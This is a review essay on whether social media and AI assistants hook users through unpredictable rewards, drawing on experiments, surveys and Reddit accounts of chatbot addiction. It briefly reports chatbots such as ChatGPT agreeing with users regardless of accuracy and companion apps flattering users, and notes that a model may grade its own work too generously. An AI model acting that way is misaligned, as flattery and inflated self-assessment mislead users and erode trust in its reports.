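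The experiment varied how many likes people got but not how unpredictable the likes were. In both the high-reward and low-reward halves, the number was drawn at random from ten equally likely values, so it was equally unpredictable in each. The equations have no term for unpredictability either. Lindström and colleagues point out that their theory predicts shorter waits at higher reward rates on both ratio schedules, where rewards depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules, where they depend on the time elapsed. Their results therefore cannot distinguish between the two. Posting a photograph eight hours earlier is a change in engagement that many people would be happy to make, and Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not directly show whether intense use is harmful or addictive.

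### Reward learning mixed with habit

People may also keep posting at a certain pace just because they have been posting at that pace. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tried to separate this repetition from learning. They used data from 2,696 Twitter users who had filled in a happiness questionnaire on a University of Pennsylvania website and volunteered their account names. Each had posted at least 80 times in the year around the questionnaire. The researchers merged posts made within five minutes of each other because the first would have had little time to collect likes before the next appeared.

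The researchers first explored the data of 1,138 users (the discovery sample). They then publicly registered an analysis plan and applied it to the other 1,558 users (the confirmatory sample). Registering the plan made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gave the most attractive result. In both samples, they compared seven models of what determines how long a user waits before posting again.

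| Model | What determines the wait |
|---|---|
| Fixed pace | A constant average for each user |
| Changing pace | An average that gradually rises or falls, for unstated reasons |
| Habit | The user's own recent pace, whatever the likes |
| Reward learning, one rate | The likes the user has come to expect |
| Reward learning, two rates | The same, with different speeds of learning from good and bad surprises |
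| Mixed, one rate | Habit and reward learning together |
| Mixed, two rates | Habit and reward learning together, with two speeds of learning |

In the mixed models, a number called the habit weight determines how much each part contributes. Suppose a user has lately posted every three days, but her recent likes would favour posting daily. The higher the habit weight, the closer she stays to posting every three days instead of moving towards daily posting.

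The mixed models fitted best in both samples. Of the two, the version with two learning rates did better in the discovery sample and the version with one rate did better in the confirmatory sample, so there was little sign that people learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Both mixed models also fitted the confirmatory sample better than Lindström and colleagues' model did. Mixed models still fitted best when the researchers counted retweets instead of likes as the reward.

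Turner and colleagues also looked for a specific trace of reward learning, because the best of seven models can still be a bad one. If people learn from likes, they should post again sooner after a post that does better than their recent ones. The researchers simulated users with each model and measured this effect, with a negative coefficient meaning a shorter wait. The effect was absent, as expected, in the three models without reward learning. The coefficient was −0.050 and −0.041 in the two models with reward learning alone, and −0.011 and −0.016 in the mixed models. For real users it was −0.031. Real users therefore reacted to likes, and more strongly than users simulated with the winning model. The researchers call this procedure exploratory because they had not registered it in advance.

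People who posted more often had higher habit weights and kept a more consistent pace over long stretches. The link with habit weight was clear but weak, accounting for about 1 per cent of the differences in how often people post, compared with about 6 per cent for consistency of pace. It is uncertain whether frequent posters also responded less to likes. Their overall speed of learning from likes did not differ from that of less frequent posters. They adjusted less after a post that earned fewer likes than expected, but only in the model with two learning rates, and that result only just passed a one-sided test once the researchers allowed for each person's number of posts.

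The distinction affects what might help someone who posts too much. Hiding likes should slow her down if they keep her posting. But Turner and colleagues suggest that if she mostly repeats her own routine, changing her rewards may do less than changing the screens and settings that trigger it. The finding also makes conditioning harder to measure from current behaviour. Likes could have established a routine years ago that no longer depends on them, and comparing this week's likes with this week's posts would miss their influence. The Twitter data cannot show that this happened, because the researchers did not follow people from their first posts.

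"Habit" also has a narrower meaning here than in laboratory work, namely repetition that likes do not explain. A librarian who recommends a book every weekday morning as part of her job would look strongly habitual, although she could stop tomorrow if her employer asked. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between well-being and either habit weight or learning speed. But their questionnaire measured happiness and purpose, so it could have missed distress specifically about social media.

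### An app designed to create a habit

The librarian's case shows why researchers test for habit by making the reward worthless. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) reports such a test, run on people's own phones. Earlier experiments had mostly failed to show that people form habits through long practice, perhaps because participants practised only briefly and in an unfamiliar room. Gera and colleagues instead gave participants a game they could open at any hour during their daily lives.

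Players landed a spaceship on a planet, tapped the screen to clear some ice, and found either gold or a worthless rock. Each visit lasted about ten seconds and cost one unit of gold. About one visit in three yielded 15 units, worth real money, so players made a net gain of four units per visit on average. They opened the app an average of 122 times a day, though the median was about 54.

Then, without warning, the warehouse that stored the gold filled up for a day. This happened on the third day for one group and on the tenth for two others. A person who kept opening the app after the message still used up a unit on each visit but could no longer earn anything.

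Longer practice did make people less sensitive to the change. The regression results imply that visits fell to about 12 per cent of the previous day's level after short practice, and to 23 and 28 per cent in the two groups with long practice. Even the long-practice groups gave up roughly three-quarters of their visits as soon as the gold became worthless. A cluster analysis suggested that long practice had divided people into a habitual subgroup and one that still acted deliberately. However, the short and long groups did not differ on average (0.47 and 0.45) on the score the researchers had designed to measure each person's flexibility, so the evidence for the effect depends partly on how it is measured.

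More surprisingly, people who had used the app most were better at stopping when its rewards became worthless. Gera and colleagues suggest that strong motivation may help people resist a habit. The Twitter study measured something different, so its finding that frequent posters looked more habitual does not necessarily contradict this one. Keen players of the gold game had reason to track closely what a visit was worth, while frequent posters on Twitter never faced a day when likes became worthless. Neither result justifies treating heavy use as a sign of habit.

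All three groups found gold on about one visit in three, so the experiment cannot show whether unpredictable gold creates habits faster than reliable gold. A fourth group that earned five units on every visit, for the same average income, would have made that comparison possible.

### Changing when notifications arrive

A few experimenters have changed when phones deliver notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) start from the premise that notifications work like a slot machine, because they arrive at unpredictable times and vary in interest. They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India and installed an app that controlled when notifications arrived. After a normal week, the app randomly assigned each person to spend two weeks receiving notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three daily batches (at 9am, 3pm and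 9pm), or not at all. People knew which arrangement they had, and they could still open any app to look for messages.

People who got their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive, less stressed, in a better mood and more in control of their phones than people whose phones worked as usual. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing something. The original abstract reports productivity as both higher and lower in the three-batch group, but *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, the researchers' later summary, reports it as higher.

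In that summary they describe batching as a change from an intermittent to a fixed schedule, and therefore as support for the conditioning account. But three deliveries a day also means far fewer interruptions than usual, which alone could explain why people felt calmer. Hourly batches are a better test of predictability because they were equally predictable and came more often, but in the abstract they attribute the benefits only to three batches a day. Participants also rated these outcomes themselves each day, knowing what the app was doing to their phones. Another 108 people dropped out or answered too few surveys to count, at similar rates whether or not their notifications were changed.

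*Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a later preregistered experiment with 205 people, used software to log phone use while some participants turned off notifications for a week. Those participants checked their phones as often as the others and spent as much time on them. They did not feel more in control, less distracted or more productive. They rated their checking as less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out. This agrees with Fitz's finding that removing notifications altogether brings little benefit, and it suggests that most people keep checking for reasons other than notifications.

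Reinforcement schedules offer an explanation. A notification signals that checking the phone will now be rewarded, so the user can leave it alone until it buzzes. The notification does not itself reward any particular action, because it arrives whatever she is doing. With notifications off, replies still arrive at unpredictable times, but she has to check to find them. Her checks are then rewarded on a variable-interval schedule, like those of someone waiting for a letter. Turning notifications off therefore removes interruptions but gives people more reason to check in case something has arrived.

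The same reasoning weakens the claim that Fitz and colleagues changed a reward schedule. Their experiment made notifications predictable, but messages still arrived as irregularly as before. A participant who opened a messaging app at noon could find a reply before the three o'clock batch of notifications.

### Paying people to use less

Compulsive use goes against the user's own intentions. In *Beyond the Buzz*, Fitz and colleagues had people rate each day whether they had used their phones more than they wanted to, and a week without notifications did not change these ratings. In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for overuse in people's behaviour, using a randomised experiment. One treatment paid people to reduce their social media use for a limited time, and the other let them set limits on their future screen time. In a June 2026 policy brief,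 also titled *Digital addiction*, they describe the participants as roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, and the products as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Each treatment tests for one ingredient of addiction as economists define it. The first is habit formation, meaning that using something now makes a person want more of it later. If social media are habit-forming, people who cut down for a while should want them less afterwards and keep using them less when the payments end, which is what happened. The second is a lack of self-control, meaning that people act differently in the moment than they would choose to in advance. People without this problem gain nothing from a limit on their own phones, but when Allcott and colleagues offered such limits, use fell substantially.

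They then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. For a person who spends two hours a day on these apps, that would be about 37 minutes. Other results suggested that people pay little attention to how today's use affects tomorrow's and only partly recognise their own lack of self-control.

This is the strongest evidence here that ordinary users spend more time on their phones than they intend. It does not establish compulsive use, which also involves harm. Brookings (2026) acknowledges that the DSM does not recognise social media addiction and that researchers dispute its definition, but argues that the economic ingredients correspond closely to the main features of gambling disorder. The correspondence is loose for mild cases. A person who would prefer to spend 83 minutes a day on her phone and spends 120 has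 a self-control problem by this measure, but few clinicians would diagnose her with a disorder. The experiment also took place in 2020, when the pandemic had closed many of the places where people might have spent their time instead.

The experiment provides even less evidence about unpredictable rewards, because the economists changed the price of using the apps and the ease of stopping, but not the content. A lack of self-control doesn't imply that the rewards are unpredictable, since people can also lack self-control with things that please them every time, such as crisps. The lasting effect of the payments fits conditioning less well than it may seem to. Being paid to use an app less is not extinction, so on Skinner's account one might expect users to return to their old level when the payments stop, as his pigeons did after years away. Users may have stayed below that level because they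 had found something else to do in the evenings, or because friends who got fewer replies from them wrote less often.

### Do apps pay out like slot machines?

Whether an app follows the same rule as a slot machine depends on what the user is doing in it.

| Action | Possible reward | Closest schedule | Does acting more often bring more rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling to the next post | Something worth seeing | Random ratio, if the odds stay constant | Yes |
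| Opening the app to look for replies | A message | Variable interval | Very little |
| Publishing a post | Likes, in varying numbers | A ratio schedule with rewards of varying size | Probably, up to a point |

Scrolling is the best candidate for a random-ratio schedule. Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021), in *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, argue that news feeds reward people on this schedule because interesting items turn up unpredictably. They did not measure how often these items appear. A random-ratio schedule also requires the odds of a reward to be the same on every scroll, which may not be true of a feed. If the software puts the most promising posts at the top, the odds get worse as the user scrolls down, which should give her a reason to stop. If it learns her tastes as she scrolls, the odds may improve.

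Their own survey of 411 young adults measured motives for using social media. People who checked social media more often were more likely to want approval, compare themselves with others, fear missing out or look for enjoyable content. Time spent on the sites was related to different motives, such as expressing oneself or picking arguments. This fits the division in the table, since different rewards may drive checking and scrolling, but a single survey cannot show whether the motive or the behaviour came first.

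Posting is harder to classify. In the meme experiment nearly every post earned some likes, so reinforcement was close to continuous, though the rewards varied in size. The typical Twitter user in Turner's confirmatory sample averaged only about one like per post. If likes fell at random around that average, about 37 per cent of posts (e^−1) would get none, and the true share is probably higher because likes tend to cluster on a few popular posts. Many Twitter users are therefore on an intermittent schedule, while a celebrity on the same platform is on a continuous one. Turner and colleagues modelled posting as a ratio schedule, in which the time between posts doesn't affect the number of likes, but they consider that assumption unlikely to hold in practice. Someone who posts every ten minutes may get fewer likes per post because her followers tire of her, or more because the platform shows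 her posts to more people.

The evidence that companies intend to make rewards unpredictable is only suggestive. A founder of the dating app Tinder has acknowledged taking inspiration from behaviourist psychology, and *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) describes online environments as designed mainly to serve commercial interests and hold people's attention. But a designer can take inspiration from Skinner without programming an unpredictable reward schedule, and an app can hold attention by reliably showing people good videos. A company whose software learns from engagement might well try to make disappointing posts rarer, which would move the feed away from unpredictable rewards and towards continuous reinforcement.

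Niazi (2026), in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, reviewed this literature and found no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement a variable-ratio schedule. He accepts that likes and comments arrive irregularly and could keep people engaged, but argues that going further would require information about platform design that the companies have not made public. The review is selective and has a single author, from pharmaceutical science, so it may have missed relevant evidence. But its conclusion fits the research described here, in which schedules appear as assumptions or analogies and nobody has measured one inside a commercial feed.

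Social media apps could condition their users by accident even without a programmed reward schedule, because friends reply irregularly and their photographs vary in quality. For users, it matters whether these irregular rewards make them use the apps more than regular ones would.

Makarewicz, Recław and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reward Processing in Digital Addiction*, propose testing this directly with an experiment in which people use a modified social media platform that sends many or few notifications, at fixed or variable intervals. They predict that frequent, unpredictable notifications will narrow the range of other things people do, and that cutting notifications will restore it. They say that a failure to recover would count against their theory. *Beyond the Buzz* gives some reason for doubt, since a week without notifications changed neither checking nor screen time, although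 the study did not measure the variety of people's activities.

In May 2026, Makarewicz and colleagues proposed a design for future work that would separate frequency from predictability, which Fitz's experiment did not do. Because the design varies the time between notifications, it would test the letterbox version of the claim but not the slot-machine version. To test the slot-machine version, an experimenter would have to control the feed itself. Two groups would see the same number of good posts per hundred, placed at regular intervals for one group and at random for the other, and the experimenter would measure how long each group kept scrolling.

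## What reward schedule an AI assistant delivers

With an AI assistant, the closest equivalent to scrolling a feed for a better post is asking again for a better answer. How closely this resembles playing a slot machine depends on why the answers vary and how much asking again helps.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

One cause of unpredictable output is sampling, the random draw that selects each piece of text. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, call the resulting differences between outputs "generative variability". They accept that it breaks the common design rule that an interface should respond consistently, but they consider it a strength because it lets people explore possibilities. Many systems have a setting called temperature that developers can use to make outputs more or less varied, whereas a social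 media company can't control how entertaining the posts by a user's friends are.

Uneven ability is a separate cause, since a model may handle one request well and fail at another that looks no harder. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. At 97 per cent accuracy, someone who asks twenty questions a day will get at least one wrong answer on about 46 per cent of days (1 − 0.97²⁰) and won't know in advance which question will fail.

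Ordinary work seems to produce more failures than that. Anthropic (2026), which makes the assistant Claude, had Claude judge whether tasks had succeeded in a large sample of conversations from November 2025. The estimated success rate was 66 per cent for tasks that require a college degree and 70 per cent for those that require less than a high school education. Newer models have probably improved on this, and a model may grade its own work too generously. These rates are also per task, and a user may send several messages before a task succeeds. Anthropic points out that people bring tasks they are more confident will work, so users partly determine how often they are rewarded.

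Refusals add another uncertainty. Developers train assistants to decline dangerous requests, but it isn't always clear which requests are dangerous. A novelist who asks how a character might pick a lock may get a refusal, then get a helpful paragraph after changing a few words.

Companies also replace or adjust their models, sometimes without notice, so a request that worked one day may fail the next. An update can thus change the reward schedule, much as experimenters do when they stop the payouts on a simulated slot machine. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes how people who confide in a chatbot can experience such an update as a sudden break in a relationship.

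An assistant's answers to the same prompt vary randomly even without a regenerate button. The button lets a user get another answer with a single click, and this feature makes an assistant look most like a slot machine.

Agents add uncertainty about when a result will arrive. An agent is an assistant that carries out a job of many steps, such as writing a program, and reports back when it finishes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents often fail to repeat a success on the same task, and that the computing they use varies widely between runs, so the waiting time probably does too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes inconsistent results to randomness during the job, ambiguous instructions and variation in how the agent approaches the task. The user therefore doesn't know whether the result will work or when it will come, and checking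 more often does not make it come sooner, as with waiting for a letter.

| What the user does | What she cannot foresee | Closest schedule | Does doing it more bring more rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses regenerate | Whether the next version will be better | Random ratio, if the model can do the task | Yes |
| Sends a new kind of request | Whether the model can do it at all | A ratio schedule whose odds differ by task | Yes, on tasks within the model's ability |
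| Rewords a refused request | Whether the new wording will get an answer | A ratio schedule whose odds depend on the wording | Sometimes |
| Checks on an agent | When the job will finish | Variable interval | Hardly |

An assistant therefore delivers several reward schedules, and a person may move between them within an hour. A daily count of that person's messages would combine messages sent under different schedules.

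### Four addiction pathways in chatbot interfaces

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon linked unpredictable answers to addiction in their 2025 paper *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*. According to Iyer's *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), they reviewed research on how addiction works and inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots: Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. They identified four ways these products might become addictive.

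Shen and Yoon called one pathway non-deterministic responses. A user may be happy with one answer and unhappy with the next, and they compared this uncertainty to playing a slot machine, which tends to increase dopamine release. Another pathway was the immediate, visual presentation of answers. Five of the chatbots displayed text word by word and two made it fade in, which they likened to the graphics that signal a possible win on a slot machine. They also pointed to notifications, such as emails from Character.AI that a user might take as a sign that the chatbot cares about her. The last pathway was empathy and agreement. Shen and Yoon found that ChatGPT often agreed with users whether or not the users were right, and that Replika used language that made people feel heard.

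Shen and Yoon inspected interfaces and did not measure users. They showed that answers vary, but not that the variation makes anyone use a chatbot more. The argument that uncertainty leads to addiction through dopamine has the same gaps here as in research on gambling. The features also have innocent explanations. For example, a model produces text in order, so displaying each word as it comes spares the user a wait.

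The pathways also imply different reward schedules. If a chatbot praises every idea, its praise is close to continuous reinforcement, unlike a slot machine's unpredictable payouts. One product could provide both kinds of reward, with consistent warmth and unreliable facts, and an observer could not tell from the interface which was responsible for heavy use. Shen and a larger group later studied users' own accounts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). They described the earlier patterns as theorised and reported matches in those accounts for agreeable and immediate responses, but none for non-deterministic ones.

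### Three explanations for heavy use

If a man sends an assistant eighty messages in an evening, unpredictable rewards might have conditioned him to keep going. He might instead return because the assistant reliably pleases him or saves him effort, or because he is sensibly searching for an answer that is worth the time. These explanations make different predictions.

The intermittent-reward explanation is popular among programmers. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, a developer's blog post, equates the inconsistent performance of AI models with a variable reward schedule and calls it addictive. If this is right, people should use an assistant more when the quality of its answers varies, even if the average quality stays the same. They should also keep trying long after it stops giving good answers, because people who are used to going unrewarded take longer to give up (the extinction effect).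 Hochman and Erev's button experiments suggest an exception, since variable rewards drove people away when they had a good alternative.

The steady-reward explanation is that people use an assistant because it nearly always gives them something they want or relieves something unpleasant, such as the effort of drafting a letter or the distress of being alone. If so, use should rise as the assistant becomes more reliable. Neither WHO's criteria for gaming disorder nor the definition of addiction that *Brainrot* (2026) takes from Goodman requires unpredictable rewards, and Goodman's definition refers to relief from discomfort as well as pleasure. *Brainrot* also cites a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps, which linked addiction to how available and agreeable the AI was, qualities that make its rewards more predictable.

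Some users' descriptions also fit this explanation. Software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) associated dependence mainly with getting through routine work more efficiently, and Reddit users in the study by Shen and colleagues described getting exactly what they wanted with minimal effort. But people may not notice what reinforces their behavior, so these descriptions don't rule out that unpredictability also contributes.

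According to the rational-search explanation, a user treats each answer as a draw from a range of possible answers, and tries again only while she expects the benefit to outweigh the time and effort. To do this, she needs only a rough sense of when to give up.

People can also use a variable assistant more because they are searching rationally for a good answer. Suppose assistant A always gives an answer worth 5 points, while assistant B gives answers worth 0 or 10 points with equal probability, so both average 5. Each try takes effort worth one point. With A, a second try gains nothing, so the user stops after one and comes out 4 points ahead. With B, she tries again whenever she gets a 0, which on average takes two tries and leaves her 8 points ahead. B gets twice as many messages because she can throw away the bad answers. Weisz and colleagues similarly recommend offering several outputs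 to raise the chance that one will satisfy the user.

An experiment that only made answers more variable and counted messages would therefore not separate conditioning from rational use. Allowing only one answer per request would help, because a rational user would then have no reason to prefer B if an answer worth 10 is exactly twice as good to her as one worth 5. In that case, any extra use of B would support the intermittent-reward explanation.

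| Change | Intermittent reward | Steady reward and relief | Rational search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers vary more, with the same average quality | More use | No increase, perhaps less use | More retries if she can keep the best answer |
| The assistant becomes more reliable | Less persistence after failure | More use | More requests, fewer retries for each |
| Good answers stop without warning | Long persistence if failures were already common | Quick decline, perhaps with distress | Retries end when another is not worth its cost |
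| The user learns that the task is impossible | Some further tries | No reason for further tries | No further tries |

The bottom row describes the cleanest comparison. Someone who keeps sending a request despite having good reason to believe it cannot succeed is not searching. She might be testing whether it really cannot succeed, so an experimenter would have to make that information convincing. She might also enjoy the exchange itself, which would make the failed answers a kind of reward.

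### When another try is worth its cost

A worked example shows how much retrying is sensible. A user wants the assistant to fix a spreadsheet, which would save her 30 minutes. She doesn't know whether the assistant can do it, and the chance that it can is 50 per cent. If it can, each try has a 30 per cent chance of success. Each try takes her one minute, including reading the result.

Each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After *k* failures, the probability that the assistant can do it is

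0.7^*k* / (1 + 0.7^*k*),

because a possible task would produce *k* failures in a row with probability 0.7^*k*, an impossible one would produce them with certainty, and the two kinds were equally likely at the start. The next try succeeds with 0.3 times this probability and saves 30 minutes if it does, so in minutes it is worth

9 × 0.7^*k* / (1 + 0.7^*k*).

| Failures so far | Probability that the task is possible | Probability that the next try works | Value of the next try, in minutes |
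|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 41% | 12% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 26% | 8% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 19% | 6% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 14% | 4% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 11% | 3% | 0.95 |

A rational user tries again after five failures but stops after six, when another try is worth slightly less than the minute it takes. Each further failure would lower that value again, so she has no reason to continue in the hope that the odds will improve.

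On about 56 per cent of such tasks, she will send the request six times and get nothing. Her rule is still a good one, because it saves her an average of nearly nine minutes per task after subtracting the time spent on every try. Retrying alone is therefore not evidence of compulsion, though someone reading the log of six failed tries might think she couldn't stop.

The stopping point depends on things that a log does not record. If the regenerate button and a quick glance at the result shorten each try to ten seconds, she should stop after twelve failures. Twelve is also the right number if each try still takes a minute but she starts out 90 per cent confident that the assistant can do the task. A user on her eleventh try might be compulsive, but she might also be making quick tries or have started out confident of success. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask what she expected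 before each try and what the result was worth to her, and then look for retries that she considered a waste of time.

A user who overestimates the chance of success on every new task will waste time every day, even without any conditioning. An accurate notice that the assistant cannot do something should fix this, but it might help less if a user keeps trying because of past rewards.

### How wording changes the odds

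Users of an AI assistant can make a good answer more likely by writing a better prompt, whereas slot machine players cannot affect their chance of winning.

Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Naïve PAINE*, measured something similar in models that generate images from a written prompt. These models start from random visual noise and gradually refine it into an image, so the same prompt gives a different image each time. Kim and colleagues compare this to playing slots, where every pull of the lever takes time and energy. They generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts on several models and scored the results with software that predicts which images people will prefer. The average score depended heavily on the prompt, more than on the model. The noise determined where an image fell within the range for its prompt, and noise that worked well for one prompt was of little use for another.

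The user's choice of prompt thus sets the odds of a good picture, and chance determines the result. But the 50 prompts described different pictures, so the experiment mainly shows that some pictures are harder to generate than others. It does not show how much rewording a request for the same picture can improve the result. Also, software scored the pictures, rather than people who had a particular picture in mind.

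Users' skill may affect how often Claude succeeds. In its March 2026 economic report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10 per cent higher success rate than newer users. Differences in their tasks and countries did not explain the gap. They may have learned to ask better questions, or early adopters may have been more skilled from the start.

If wording matters, the odds can change from one try to the next, so the schedule is not a true random ratio. A user who learns from each bad answer what to leave out is a little like the tenant with four unmarked keys, whose chance of success rises with every wrong one. But if the user with the spreadsheet only presses regenerate, her chance on the next try falls from 15 per cent at the start to 3 per cent after six failures, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible.

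People can also overestimate their influence. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) discusses people who have AI write large amounts of code they may never read. She compares their sense of control to that of roulette players with elaborate systems for predicting the wheel. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* also warns against superstition, since when someone adds a sentence to a prompt and gets a better result, the improvement is often due to chance.

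The order of events encourages this mistake. Suppose each try has a 30 per cent chance of success whatever the wording, and a user adds a new phrase after every failure. She stops when she succeeds, so the last phrase she added always comes just before the good answer, and she may credit it and use it again. But some odd tricks do work. The same blog post cites research in which pasting a prompt in twice improved some models' answers. Trying strange wordings may therefore be reasonable, but a user can learn very little from one success about which words helped.

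### What the answer is worth afterwards

A slot machine takes in more than it pays out on average, so gamblers lose money in the long run, whereas a try with an assistant can be worth more than the time and money spent on it. Success with an assistant also tends to end the search. A user who has a wedding toast she likes has little reason to ask for another, while a gambler who wins can spend the money on anything, including another bet.

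This difference matters most for practical tasks. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot may want only conversation, which no single reply can complete. He then enjoys the rewards only during the session, as a slot player does, although he can still feel better the next morning.

Even practical output may be worth less than it seems. Some slot machines let people bet on many lines at once and play celebratory sounds when they return only part of the stake. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back has lost 5 cents but hears the sounds of a win. Thomas argues that AI-written code can be a similar loss disguised as a win. She quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting Claude excessively and built many tools that he felt great about but hardly used. She also cites an experiment by the research group METR, with the AI tools of early 2025, in which developers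 believed they were working 20 per cent faster but were 19 per cent slower.

Thomas's argument fits what Thorndike found about timing. Plausible code appears within seconds, while its bugs may take weeks to emerge, so the pleasing first impression could reinforce prompting even when the finished program is useless. The METR result doesn't establish this, because a developer who believes that a tool saves time has a reason to use it whether or not she has been conditioned. But the result does undermine the spreadsheet example's assumption that the user can recognize a success. If she counts bad output as good, she will retry too little on the current task and bring the assistant too many new ones.

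### What changes as models improve

As good answers become nearly certain, the schedule approaches continuous reinforcement. On the extinction account, users should then give up sooner after a failure. If rewards are compelling because they are uncertain, the answers should also become less compelling. Variance, calculated with the formula *p*(1 − *p*) from the dopamine research, falls from 0.21 when 70 per cent of answers are good to 0.03 when 97 per cent are.

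Rational search also predicts less persistence. The next table repeats the spreadsheet calculation for better and worse assistants, keeping the 50% chance that the task is impossible, the 30 minutes saved and the one minute spent.

| Chance of success per try, if the task is possible | Average tries per success on possible tasks | Failures after which a rational user stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
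| 30% | 3.3 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1 |

A fall in retries after a model improves would fit both the intermittent-reward and the rational-search explanations. A company could help to distinguish them by telling half its users how often the new model succeeds and leaving the rest to find out for themselves. If users are searching rationally, the informed ones should immediately change when they stop retrying. If past rewards control their behaviour, the information should matter less than their own experience with the new model.

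Total use may rise even as persistence falls, because a reliable assistant is worth using for smaller jobs. If each try takes one minute and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and the task is known to be possible, a job must save more than 3.3 minutes to be worth trying. At 99 per cent, it need only save slightly more than one minute. A person who brought ten jobs a day and needed 3.3 tries for each, on average, would send 33 messages. If she now brings fifty jobs and nearly all succeed on the first try, she sends about 50. Her use has risen by half, even though the rewards are now almost entirely predictable.

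This would not necessarily make her safe. If the steady-reward explanation is right, she is more likely to become dependent on a more reliable assistant. She might give up quickly when it fails and still be unable to write the letter herself. Better models could reduce the risk of people chasing a good answer late into the night, but increase the risk of people becoming dependent on a product that rarely fails.

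The schedule may also stay intermittent for longer than model progress suggests, because people change what they ask for. Anthropic expects users to give Claude harder tasks as it improves, though it also expects Claude to succeed more often. The company's full January 2026 report found that success rates fell as tasks grew longer. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 70 per cent of a user's tasks. A new model raises this to 99 per cent, and she replaces half of the tasks with more ambitious ones, on which it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Her overall success rate is again about 70 per cent. She would probably now give up quickly when a familiar task fails and persist longer with the ambitious ones, so an experiment that averaged over all her requests could miss both changes.

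## User reports, surveys and chat logs

If assistants condition some of their users, those users' accounts and chat records should show signs of it. Researchers have gathered forum posts, surveys and millions of conversations without changing how anyone used an assistant. This material leaves little doubt that some people find it very hard to stop using assistants. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, and users more often describe reliable rewards than unpredictable ones.

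### Accounts on Reddit

Reddit users write under pseudonyms, which makes it easier to confess to something embarrassing. Shen and colleagues searched the site for posts about AI chatbots with words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". They collected 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025, and analyzed 334 of them, from 14 forums. Three coders sorted these entries by kind of use, symptoms and attempts to stop. The team presented the results at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, according to an announcement from the lead researcher's university, UBC (*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026).

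The coders identified three types of addiction.

| Type | What the user does | Entries | What attracts the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Becomes absorbed in fictional worlds created with chatbots | 125 | Escape from daily life, or time with an admired character |
| Pseudosocial companion | Becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner | 86 | Intimacy, free emotional support, or a listener who can't be hurt |
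| Epistemic rabbit hole | Keeps asking questions at the expense of other duties | 13 | Information |

They assigned no type to the other 110 entries. Symptoms appeared in 197 of the 334 entries. Of those, 55 per cent described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32 per cent conflict with the rest of life, 23 per cent failed attempts to cut down and 19 per cent feeling bad when unable to use it. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, had lost interest in old hobbies, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. If that account is accurate, it describes compulsive use, since the person was trying to stop and was suffering. Preoccupation alone is not enough to show compulsive use, because a novelist may also think about her characters all day.

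Posts like these can show that such cases exist and what they are like, but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for complaints of addiction and people who use a chatbot without trouble have no reason to post one. This selection also makes the numbers for each type hard to interpret. For example, someone who questions ChatGPT until three in the morning may think of it as research and never write to an addiction forum. Several users of this type had told themselves that they were being productive.

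Shen and colleagues trace the users' dependence to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with very little effort. A chatbot will play any character in any plot, and the user can adjust the tone and scene. Thirteen entries mentioned agreeableness, including one from a person with low self-esteem who enjoyed being complimented endlessly. The researchers describe this positivity as predictable. A product that gives users what they want nearly every time is close to continuous reinforcement.

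The researchers report no entries that blamed unpredictable answers, even though the coders began with Shen and Yoon's list of suspect design features, which mentions such answers. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because people often do not notice what reinforces their behavior. One user called AI search considerably more addictive than regular browsing and blamed the variety of new responses for damage to their attention span. But variety differs from unpredictable success, since every answer can be both new and satisfying.

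Attempts to quit also hint at the cause. Users said that simply breaking the habit, often by deleting the app or account, helped in 13 entries and did not help in 15. The attraction may survive deletion because extinction requires repeating the behavior without the reward. Substitutes seemed to work better. Escapist roleplayers described hobbies or other outlets, such as writing, drawing or gaming, as helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about trying them. Spending time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it but none of the three roleplayers.

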